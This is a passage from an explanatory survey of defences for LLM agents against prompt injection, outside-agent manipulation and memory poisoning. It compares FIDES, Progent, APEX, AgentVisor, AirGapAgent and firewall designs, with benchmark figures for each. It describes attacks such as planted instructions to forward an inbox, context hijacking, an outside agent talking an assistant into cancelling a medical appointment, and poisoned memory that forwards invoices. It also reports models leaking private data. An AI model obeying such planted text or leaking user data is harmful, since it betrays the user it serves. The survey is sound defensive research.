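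trust(x and y) = trusted only if both x and y are trusted

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Anna, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The same rule applies to whatever a model writes, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context influenced an answer. The answer therefore gets the combined label of everything in the context.

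Before a consequential call, the monitor makes two checks:

the decision to make the call is trusted

recipients ⊆ readers(the data being sent)

The secrecy check limits what an injection can leak but does not stop the injection itself, because planted text could still make the agent send harmless information to a recipient allowed to read it. With the trust check alone, private data can leave only if the decision to send it came from trusted text, so Costa and colleagues treat such a disclosure as intentional.

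Under these rules, an ordinary agent that reads one stranger's email can't take a consequential action for the rest of the session, because its whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES avoids this with variables, as in the dual-model pattern, but uses them only when a result has a stricter label than what the model has already read. The planner still sees the trusted parts of a result.

FIDES also gives the planner a controlled way to get information from hidden text. The quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the label records that format. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

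### Tracing one request through the email assistant

Suppose Anna and Bob are colleagues who may read a report, and the user tells the assistant to "send the report to the address in Bob's message". The assistant uses FIDES-style labels, and its policy requires the recipient of a message, but not the body, to come from a trusted source. Costa and colleagues give this policy as an example of a rule that FIDES can enforce.

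| Step | What it produces | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes the request | The instruction | Trusted | Anyone |
| 2. The software fetches Bob's message and hides it | MESSAGE | Untrusted | The user and Bob |
| 3. The quarantined model looks for an address in it | ADDRESS | Untrusted | The user and Bob |
| 4. The software fetches the report and hides it | REPORT | Trusted | The user, Anna and Bob |
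| 5. The planner proposes sending REPORT to ADDRESS | The decision to send | Trusted | Anyone |
| 6. The monitor checks the call | Refusal, because ADDRESS is untrusted | | |

The decision in step 5 is trusted because the planner has received only the user's instruction and the names of some variables. If Bob's message also contained a planted instruction to forward the inbox, that instruction would never reach the planner. At worst, it would cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address.

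The monitor refuses the call even if Bob's message is genuine, because it has no way to verify that. The user did ask for that address, so the sensible next step is to show them the actual address and where it came from. If the user approves it, the monitor still has to make the secrecy check. Anna's address passes, but a stranger's fails unless the user deliberately adds the stranger to the report's list of readers.

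The dual-model pattern without labels would have sent the report at step 5. An ordinary agent with labels but no variables would have become untrusted at step 2, and then could not have sent the report even to an address the user had typed.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, but with the checks on, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. FIDES differs in that it can complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

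| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Travel is the exception because its policy allows many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, provided no secrets leak. The checks therefore don't reduce the number of travel tasks the ordinary agent completes, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and newer ones should handle variables even better. But many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES is meant to block those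 tasks however capable the model is.

AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that the labels were correct. The zero result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but not how often a real company would get them wrong.

### Progent's rules for each call

Progent puts a filter between an agent and its tools without changing the agent. Each rule in its policy allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is alice". Forbidding rules take priority over allowing ones, and the filter blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message explaining why and can continue the task.

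Writing rules by hand for every request would be hopeless, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Many tasks then need more permissions along the way. In the example that Shi, He and colleagues use, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The policy-writing model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
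3. The agent looks up the name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails.
5. The agent posts the summary as planned.

The policy-writing model reads tool results when it proposes changes, so planted text can fool it too. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions about all possible arguments at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

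A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Step 3 passes this test. Step 2 fails because the new policy allows calls that the old one didn't, so someone has to approve the change. The agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and left the share of completed tasks roughly unchanged. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi, He and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel because, they say, Progent isn't meant to stop them.

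In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing, and the 1.0 percent measures how well GPT-4o writes rules. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which reduced attack success to 2.5 percent on its own. When a security-minded person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check, but ordinary users approve many things they shouldn't.

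*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead its update mechanism to loosen those policies. The solver partly addresses this by detecting any loosening, but a person or a further rule still has to reject it.

Progent also checks only an argument's value, not its source. For the request about Bob's message, its first policy might allow email to any recipient, and the report would then go to whatever address the message contained. If the policy named no recipient, adding the address would count as an expansion and Progent would prompt the user. FIDES reliably prompts the user in this case, while Progent does so only if its model has written a strict enough rule. Progent's advantage is that it can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent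 without changes to the agent's code, but its rules don't cover built-in tools that bypass the proxy.

### An adaptive test on a small model

These headline figures all come from fixed sets of attacks. Several screening methods looked nearly perfect on such tests before attackers adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an attack designed for it, which presented the harmful action to the rule-writing model as a routine step that the user had already authorised. The agent and the rule-writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They ran the test three times on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings.

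| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its polite disguise made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. If so, the low figure is partly due to a weak attack. The office tasks don't test Progent, because the small model ignored the planted text there even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the averages are 38.7, 6.4 and 4.0 percent.

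The test shows that one handwritten attack failed against one defence on one weak model. Nobody ran the kind of automated search that had broken most screening methods. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome because their company builds security tools on this kind of design. The reported drawbacks are easier to believe. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The agent also completed far fewer tasks with Progent than without it, whereas an agent running on GPT-4o had completed almost as many, probably because a small model writes clumsy rules.

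### Contracts, auditors and proofs

Researchers in 2026 have tried to make the policy fit the user's request more closely. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that turns the request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and, for each argument, where its value may come from. For the request about Bob's message, it could permit one email with the report attached, to an address found in that message. When the agent proposes an action, APEX traces each argument back to check whether the contract and the record of earlier tool calls account for it. An extra Cc recipient would fail this check.

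APEX also plants unique markers in some of the untrusted content that the agent reads, in places where no legitimate step of the task would pick them up. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information it should not have used, and APEX stops the action.

The paper that introduced APEX compares it with earlier defences, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model throughout. The ASB attacks in the table add hostile tools to the ones the task needs.

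| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attack success | ASB: tasks completed, no attack | ASB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | 94.9% | 0.2% | 92.2% | 51.1% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 1.1% | 88.2% | 13.8% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, marking untrusted text beat both CaMeL and Progent, which suggests that the benchmark's old attacks no longer distinguish strong defences from weak ones, although ASB's attacks do. When an automated search adapted the attacks on a subset of ASB, their success rate against CaMeL rose from 10.8 to 26.3 percent, while the rate against APEX stayed at zero. This is the best evidence so far that enforcement outside the model can fail against adaptive attacks. One possible reason is that ASB includes hostile tools, and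 such designs usually trust the tool list. APEX's results call for some caution because its inventors ran the tests, although they did not devise the adaptive search.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the monitor. The monitor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a tidied history of earlier calls, but not the raw emails or web pages. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If any check fails, it returns a structured explanation and the agent tries again. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65 percent and an average loss of 1.45 percent in completed tasks.

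AgentVisor uses a model to judge requests that would be hard to write rules for, but this means giving up two of the 1972 requirements. Nobody can verify a language model the way they can verify a short list of rules. And after a refusal, the agent's second attempt runs without another audit, so mediation isn't complete. The history the auditor reads also includes short summaries of tool results, which may contain some of a stranger's text. Ying and colleagues tested handwritten attacks but no optimised ones, so the effect of these gaps is unknown.

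Garby and colleagues instead tried to prove that the labels can be trusted. They designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a program passes the labels on. A program can start a fresh conversation with the model or branch off a temporary one, so developers can build the dual-model pattern themselves. Developers must use an explicit command to upgrade untrusted data to trusted, and a reviewer can find that command.

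Their main theorem is that data can influence only results with the same label or a stricter one. It covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The theorem describes the actual software that calls the model, so the usual gap between a proof and the product doesn't arise. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The theorem doesn't rule out such attacks, because it guarantees only that labels follow the data, and the developer chooses the labels and policies.

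### Wrong labels at the source

Narisetty and colleagues write that every system they surveyed does not fully specify how data gets its first label. The usual assumption that the user's own input is trusted fails for pasted text. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data that someone forgot to label as trusted, which is the more dangerous default.

Secrecy labels are also guesses. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although the email may since have gone to others. Some labels can be more reliable, because a mail server can authenticate the domain a message came from and outsiders can't tamper with certain timestamps. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a detector has cleared it, but warn against relying too much on this because the guarantee would then be only as strong as the detector.

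### What the choice of action gives away

An agent can leak a secret without sending it. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. A supplier who receives the email learns something about the balance, even if the email doesn't mention it. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

FIDES deliberately allows implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that stopping them would mean banning almost every outward action after the agent had read anything secret, and they point out that phones and browsers make the same compromise. CaMeL tracks some implicit flows, but the paper that introduced it demonstrates two leaks of this type, and Garby and colleagues describe others. One arises because CaMeL labels the steps a program takes but misses what an observer can infer from a step it skipped. Another reveals only whether the policy blocked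 a run, but software outside the tracked part retries failed runs, so an attacker could collect one yes-or-no answer after another.

The LLMbda calculus tracks these flows and stops a program that would leak through them. The stop itself can still reveal something, and Garby and colleagues put a limit on how much. Take two runs that differ only in the secret, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that they fail to finish. Then

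difference in what an outsider sees ≤ ½ × (p₁ + p₂).

If both runs always finish, the outsider learns nothing from the results. If each run fails 2 percent of the time, the two sets of results can differ by at most 2 percent.

For most users, implicit flows are a smaller worry than a wrong label, because they leak information slowly and the attacker needs some way to watch what the agent does. They matter more for an agent that handles the same valuable secret many times a day.

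### Harm within a permitted action

In the example of the schedule sent to the boss, the agent sends the intended email to the right person, but the email may still contain a stranger's lies. It doesn't violate the plan, the labels or the rules. Neither do the hotel attacks that Progent left out, or a summary that misleads the user, which CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent.

The contract in APEX has a more serious version of this problem. If the user tells the assistant to use the address in Bob's message and an attacker has taken over Bob's account, the contract authorises sending the report to the attacker. FIDES would stop and ask the user first. APEX accepts the user's instruction as authorisation, so it interrupts less often but leads to a worse outcome when the message is false. APEX places such cases outside its threat model because the gap lies in what the user authorised.

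A stricter policy can also require the content of a message to be trusted. This works for payments, where the account number and amount should come from the user or a verified record, but not for an assistant whose job is to summarise what other people have written.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Users often want the agent to act on a stranger's message, for example by adding a requested meeting to the calendar. FIDES can handle this by having the quarantined model output yes or no to whether the message requests a meeting. The planner receives only that output, and a second query puts the date and participants into a fixed format for the calendar tool. A hostile email could create an unwanted meeting but couldn't make the assistant do anything else.

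"Do whatever Alice's list says" is a much harder request to handle, because the user has let the email's contents determine the agent's actions. APEX's contract can't fully express such a request. The APEX paper suggests explicit limits on who may give instructions and what they may authorise, with the user's approval whenever those limits change. Progent already asks for approval when the list requires new permissions, and CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, since an attacker can try to deceive the user each time the system asks for approval.

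How much strict rules limit an agent depends on its job. Costa and colleagues found that only 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on what the agent reads, so an email assistant could probably work under strict rules. It could read, summarise and draft freely, and choose from a short list of follow-up actions based on a fixed-format answer. It would stop and ask the user when a stranger's text supplies a recipient, calls for a new type of action or would change a stored preference.

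## Exchanging messages with outside agents

Some companies now let customers deal with an AI agent, so a user's assistant may negotiate with another agent. To plan a trip to Berlin for under €2,000, for example, the assistant has to ask a travel company's agent what is available, answer its questions and revise the plan. If the assistant checked with the user whenever the other agent's text changed the plan, it would have to stop at almost every message. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues argue in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES don't suit this situation because they assume that trusted text alone can determine the agent's actions.

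### Three ways the conversation can go wrong

Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *ConVerse*, wrote hundreds of test cases in which a travel, property or insurance company's agent turns against the user. The cases involve three kinds of harm:

- Needless disclosure. A property company's agent asks about a couple's retirement plans, supposedly to find them a suitable home. The assistant hands over their savings goals when a general description would do.
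- Preference override. The user sets a budget and lists what a home must have. The outside agent talks the assistant into an expensive house plus management and travel services that nobody asked for.
- Tool misuse. The user lets the assistant check a calendar to arrange viewings, and the outside agent persuades it to cancel a medical appointment.

All three requests sound like ordinary business, so they are hard for a detector to spot. The outside agent needn't be criminal, since a company that only wants to sell more has reason to try the first two. Preference override here means a bad decision within one conversation, not a lasting change in what the assistant remembers about its user.

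### Contextual integrity

Judging whether a disclosure is needless requires a standard for which disclosures are appropriate. Most research on this problem takes its standard from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit its context, rather than as secrecy. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is passed on. A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the situation.

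A patient's diagnosis may properly go to a doctor but not to a landlord. The purpose can also matter, even when the recipient is the same. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which a company needs to deliver a parcel but not to answer a product question. A FIDES-style list of permitted readers doesn't capture that difference in purpose.

The theory doesn't supply the norms. In 2006 Barth and colleagues showed how to write norms from legislation in formal logic, but their method takes the norms as given. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy, so a fixed filter can't settle every case. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) mentions a criticism that AI researchers have adopted only parts of the theory and neglected others, such as how norms change over time.

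### AirGapAgent's yes-or-no filter

An obvious design is to give the assistant the user's whole profile and tell it to share only what is appropriate. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) showed in *AirGapAgent* how an outsider can defeat this by misrepresenting the context, for instance by inventing an emergency. They call this context hijacking and consider it harder to stop than attempts to extract a fixed secret. A model can learn never to reveal a password, but it should reveal a medical history in some situations, so the attacker only has to convince it that this is one of them.

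AirGapAgent therefore chooses the data before the conversation begins. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and profile and decides for each item whether the task calls for sharing it. A separate model then talks to the outsider and has only the approved items:

data available in the conversation = minimiser(user's task, user's profile)

The minimiser doesn't receive the outsider's words, so they can't influence the choice. An outsider who completely fools the second model still gets only the approved items. If a doctor needs something the minimiser withheld, the request goes to the user.

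In tests with Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94 percent of private data normally, but only 45 percent when attacked with a single hijacking question. AirGapAgent protected 97 percent under the same attack. But each test had only one question and one answer, and the data came from 20 invented profiles with 26 neatly labelled fields.

Real messages can mix information the outside agent needs with private details. In one of the ConVerse emails, the number of bedrooms a couple needs appears alongside a fertility appointment and a father's job title. A yes-or-no filter can only pass or block the whole email. It also can't make a fact less detailed, for example when an insurer needs the approximate value of someone's assets but not an itemised list.

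### A firewall on each side

Abdelnabi and colleagues put one firewall between the outside agent and the assistant, and another between the assistant and the user's data.

The message firewall, which they call the Language Converter, processes each incoming message in three steps:

1. A language model reads the message and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as dates, star rating and price per night.
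2. Ordinary code checks the form against a schema, as it might for a tool result, and deletes any field or value that the schema doesn't permit.
3. The code replaces names with identifiers such as "hotel_1", and puts the real names back when the assistant replies.

The form has between 112 and 217 fields, depending on the type of business. None is for a general message, so an outside agent cannot send the assistant urgent appeals, flattery or planted instructions.

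The data firewall, or Data Abstraction Firewall, is a language model that rewrites the user's data before the assistant receives it. It follows written rules on what to pass on, what to make less precise and what to block. Under the travel rules, for example, it passes on food allergies unchanged, replaces a traveller's exact age with "adult" and removes passport details. It receives only the rules and the data, not the outsider's messages or the assistant's query. Abdelnabi and colleagues placed the firewall before the assistant because a filter on the assistant's replies would work on text that the outsider had already influenced.

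### One hotel offer and one home address

In the worked example, a travel agent offers the Marriott Potsdamer Platz in Berlin and a cheaper hotel. The agent also asks how much the user usually spends on travel and where the user works, mentioning a possible company discount. The table shows how the message firewall handles the Marriott offer and the questions.

| In the message | What the code does with the form | What the assistant receives |
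|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 March | Keeps it, because both dates are valid | The two dates |
| Marriott Potsdamer Platz | Replaces the name | hotel_1 |
| Four stars | Keeps it, as a whole number from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| €145 a night | Keeps it, as a number and a listed currency | 145.0, EUR |
| Breakfast included | Keeps it, as a permitted option | Yes |
| Question about the employer | Deletes it, because the form has no such field | Nothing |
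| Possible company discount | Deletes it for the same reason | Nothing |
| Question about the budget | Keeps it, because the form has a field for it | Budget confirmation needed: yes |

The budget question gets through because a travel agent normally needs to know the budget, and the data firewall's travel rules let the assistant state the full amount for the current trip. Disclosing that amount may be normal, but it can weaken the user's bargaining position. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) simulated negotiations with a counterparty that exploits whatever it learns. A simple rule-following agent won 70 percent of the available gain on average, but won none of it when one added sentence revealed its limit. Liu deliberately made the counterparty more ruthless than today's AI negotiators, so the real loss is probably smaller. Still, contextual integrity is a test of whether a disclosure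 is appropriate, not of whether it weakens the user's position.

An outside agent asked for the user's full home address, saying a courier needed it to deliver diving and climbing equipment. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the address when no firewalls were in place. When they were, the data firewall replaced "14 Kensington Gardens, London, W8 4PT" with "London region", so the assistant didn't know the street and asked for delivery to the London area.

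However, a courier needs a more precise address than "the London area". If the delivery is genuine, contextual integrity would allow the agent to share the full address, just as it does for a parcel. The data firewall can't make that exception because it receives neither the request nor its purpose. Isolating the firewall from the outsider protects it from manipulation but also withholds part of the context that its decisions are supposed to reflect. AirGapAgent would refer a case like this to the user.

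### Results on ConVerse

ConVerse contains 864 attacks, of which 611 try to extract private information and 253 try to override preferences or misuse tools. They target 12 fictional users in travel, property and insurance. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each conversation over several turns, with the same language model playing the assistant, the outside agent and the software that holds the user's data. GPT-5 then compared the outcome with written descriptions of what counts as a failure. The table shows how often attacks succeeded across the three types of business.

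| Model | Privacy, no firewalls | Privacy, both firewalls | Security, no firewalls | Security, both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 10.2% | 60.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 16.8% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% | 10.2% | 23.9% | 1.0% |

The plans got slightly better ratings with the firewalls on. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this was because the assistant had less irrelevant material to distract it. However, under privacy attack, the firewalls reduced the share of the user's requests that GPT-5's plans covered from 96.6 to 91.5 percent.

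Gomaa and colleagues conclude from the unprotected results that more capable models leak more. This may be partly true, because a model that uses more personal details to tailor a plan has more chances to reveal them. But GPT-5 also faced a stronger attacker (GPT-5 itself) than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Information leaked more often when it seemed relevant. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed health data in 96 percent of the attacks targeting it in insurance, compared with 50 percent in property.

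A further test on the travel cases, with GPT-5, separated the effects of the two firewalls.

| Defence | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firewall | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data firewall only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Message firewall only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The message firewall helped more than the data firewall, even for privacy, because it removes an outside agent's pretext for asking a question and often the question itself. The data firewall also reduced security failures, since many security attacks begin by extracting information. The last two security figures represent about one and three successful attacks out of some 90, a difference too small to show that adding the data firewall made security worse.

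Abdelnabi and colleagues also built their own version of AirGapAgent for comparison. It let through 67.3 percent of privacy attacks, while the two firewalls together let through 5.5 percent. The comparison favours the firewalls in two ways. AirGapAgent has nothing like the message firewall, so it is fairer to compare it with the data firewall alone, which let through 29.3 percent. The test also used the two fictional travellers whose conversations had helped to produce the firewalls' rules. Even so, the gap is large enough that coarsening data probably works better than passing or blocking it whole.

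### How far the guarantee goes

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the message firewall's guarantees as structural and say they "hold regardless of attack sophistication". This is right for free text, because the assistant won't read a planted instruction no matter how an outsider phrases it.

But the firewall's code checks only the form of a value, so an invented price or rating passes if it has the right type and range. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that a false offer may become more convincing because the firewall removes pushy language that might have aroused suspicion. They consider this an old fraud problem that booking platforms, reviews and the law already address. They also suggest checking numbers against a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

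*PCM* (2026), a study of messages between agents, found that authenticating a sender, as digital signatures do, doesn't protect against a sender who lies. It does help to check what the sender asserts against records that the sender did not write. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) finds a related weakness in AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, where a correctly signed payment order can still differ from what the user wanted.

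Preference override also remains possible. About three quarters of the security failures that got past both firewalls were of this kind, mostly in insurance. The outside agent proposed real products that the user didn't need, and the form had fields for them. The firewall can't determine whether the user wants an add-on, so the assistant has to. In the other failures, the assistant made the mistake on its own. For example, when one user asked it to tell a manager about some days away, it also sent the holiday details.

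The data firewall offers a weaker guarantee. Its design isolates it from the outsider, but a model does the rewriting, following rules that another model (Claude Sonnet 4) derived from sample conversations. The rules carried over well to new users. In travel with GPT-5, 9.1 percent of privacy attacks succeeded against users whose conversations had not contributed to the rules, compared with 6.4 percent against users whose conversations had. Rules based on less data also worked, although that test had only 12 attacks of each type. Nothing guarantees that the rules are complete, and Abdelnabi and colleagues note that sample conversations show what people did, not what they would approve of on reflection.

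The rewriting can also introduce errors. In one published example, a user pays €95, €45 and €180 a month for three insurance policies, a total of €320. The data firewall rewrote this total as a "moderate range (€100–200)", and the assistant passed the false figure on to the insurer. GPT-5 scored the answer 9 out of 10 for appropriateness because it was judging privacy, not accuracy.

The judge could also be too strict. Most of the remaining privacy failures differed from the reference answer only in level of detail, such as naming rock climbing and scuba diving instead of "high-risk adventure activities". Some of the failures without the firewalls were presumably just as harmless, so the difference between the rates with and without firewalls is more reliable than either rate alone. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government institutes, also found gaps in automated judging when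 they tested agents for data leaks.

Several coarse facts can still identify someone when combined. Few families from one region will share the same allergy, accessibility needs and travel dates. The data firewall doesn't calculate what these facts reveal together.

The design also assumes that the user's own data is trustworthy. This is a serious limitation for the email assistant, because an instruction planted in an old email would bypass the message firewall.

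A fixed form suits travel, property and insurance because their offers consist mostly of prices, dates and standard options. It suits open-ended work much less, such as two agents writing code together or the assistant reading an article, because more of the fields would have to hold free text, which the firewall replaces with identifiers. Even in travel, an assistant that sees only "hotel_1" can't recognise a hotel its user disliked last year.

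No one in these tests tried to break the firewalls. The outside agents pursued a fixed set of goals and had instructions to drop an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resisted. An adaptive attacker would probably gain less against these firewalls than against a detector, because rewording a message doesn't create a new field. The more likely danger is an attacker who makes better use of the existing fields. Another limitation is that Abdelnabi and Gomaa helped create both the firewalls and the benchmark.

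### Newer models and other defences

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models are now old, so their failure rates without firewalls are a poor guide to current products. Later tests have covered newer models, but without these firewalls. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1 arranged meetings and bought goods for a user. They completed nearly every task, but when buying, they accepted prices that gave almost all the available value to the seller. Telling them to press for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, but raised its score on purchases by only 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale. The test doesn't measure leaks, but it suggests that a year of progress had not made models good at defending a user's interests. Removing sales talk wouldn't fix that, because these sellers got good prices even when they weren't trying to manipulate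 anyone.

Another approach keeps the conversation in ordinary language and adds a second model to advise the assistant. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, compared this approach with a fixed privacy instruction and a guard model that blocks improper messages. They then repeated the test with attackers using strategies improved by automated search.

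| Defence | Private items protected, ordinary attacker | Private items protected, improved attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 8.8% |
| Privacy instruction | 48.1% | 11.8% |
| Guard model | 47.0% | 19.6% |
| Advice from a second model | 75.9% | 38.1% |

Training the adviser on its failures raised protection against improved attackers from 32.3 to 79.5 percent in one set-up. The guard model sometimes allowed a leak because nothing had stopped the private data from reaching the assistant, which it treated as a sign that sharing was acceptable. This supports the decision to keep the data firewall away from the conversation.

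Some information leaks without appearing in any message. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) shows that an opponent can infer a user's private limit from the pattern of offers, even if the limit stays encrypted. Adding controlled randomness to the offers made these inferences 43 to 50 percent less accurate in 3,000 simulated negotiations. Neither firewall deals with this kind of leak, because an offer is a legitimate part of the conversation.

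Liu's test is useful evidence on preference override because code, rather than a model, scored most of it. It covered 17 models with downloadable weights, none larger than 120 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the strongest models behave. Of the agreements they reached, 48 percent broke the user's limits, exceeded the agent's authority or revealed something confidential. For one model, Liu added a code check on binding steps, such as accepting an offer. The check stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosures, because it didn't read the messages. The share of negotiations that ended well and without any breach hardly changed. A check like this can hold the assistant to a spending limit however persuasive the outside agent is, but it can't get the user a good deal.

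## How outsiders alter an agent's stored memory of its user

A false entry in the email assistant's memory can do harm repeatedly, whereas an outside agent that talks the assistant into a bad purchase gets only one purchase. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates the user's preferences and says to forward outgoing invoices to a particular address. An agent without persistent memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference may forward every future invoice, long after the email has left its context.

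The attack works only if the agent stores the false entry, recalls it in a later session and acts on it. Some researchers count an attack as successful once the entry is stored, while others also require a later effect, so their reported success rates can differ widely without contradicting each other.

### Four ways a note gets written

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers a write and what determines its content.

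| Channel | What triggers the write | What determines the content | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself | The user asks it to copy Anna in on contracts |
| Standing policy | New content that seems worth keeping | The model's judgement, under a rule in the system prompt | It saves the accountant's address from an email signature |
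| Summarising a session | A full context window, or the end of the session | The summarising prompt and the model | It condenses a morning's mail into a few notes |
| Turning a task into a procedure | A task that went well or needed a new approach | The model's judgement | It saves the steps for filing an expense claim |

Users benefit from all four channels, and few would want to approve every note. But the model draws on its whole context when it writes, so a stranger's email can influence any channel, including the first, which only the user should be able to use.

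The other three channels don't require a request. Under OpenClaw's standing policy, for example, the model was to save whatever information it judged relevant or important. Prompts for summarising rarely include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and a claim repeated in a document tends to look important. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the danger on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock. A web page containing planted instructions influenced the agent's summary of the session, so the agent stored the instructions and could later send out the user's conversation history. Unit 42 attributed this to prompt injection in general, not to a flaw in Bedrock.

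Stored procedures are a particularly valuable target because the agent follows them as instructions, whereas it uses stored facts only to inform its reasoning. HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, also revises its procedures after using them. If a planted step runs without an error, HERMES treats it as confirmed, and later steps may depend on it.

### Why agents trust their own notes

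An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's context. If the text is stored in the agent's memory, the agent's own software brings it back into context later, so the attacker only has to succeed once.

Storing the text also often moves it to a more privileged place in the model's input. A web page reaches the model as a tool result, which the software can screen and mark as untrusted. HERMES, however, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, and the Bedrock agent added its session summaries to the prompts that direct its work. In MemoryDojo, the software puts recalled notes directly before the user's request. Narisetty and colleagues classify persistent memory as untrusted, but these designs place it alongside text the model is supposed to follow.

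A note that came from a stranger's email may later look like something the user said, because the model has often rewritten it in its own words, perhaps as a statement about what the user prefers. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so neither the model nor the user can easily trace the note back to the email.

If the agent acts on a false entry and then records what it did, that record becomes a second false entry. Yang and colleagues found this kind of spread in all five memory systems they tested. They suggest that several matching entries can make a false instruction look like an established practice.

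### Commands and false statements

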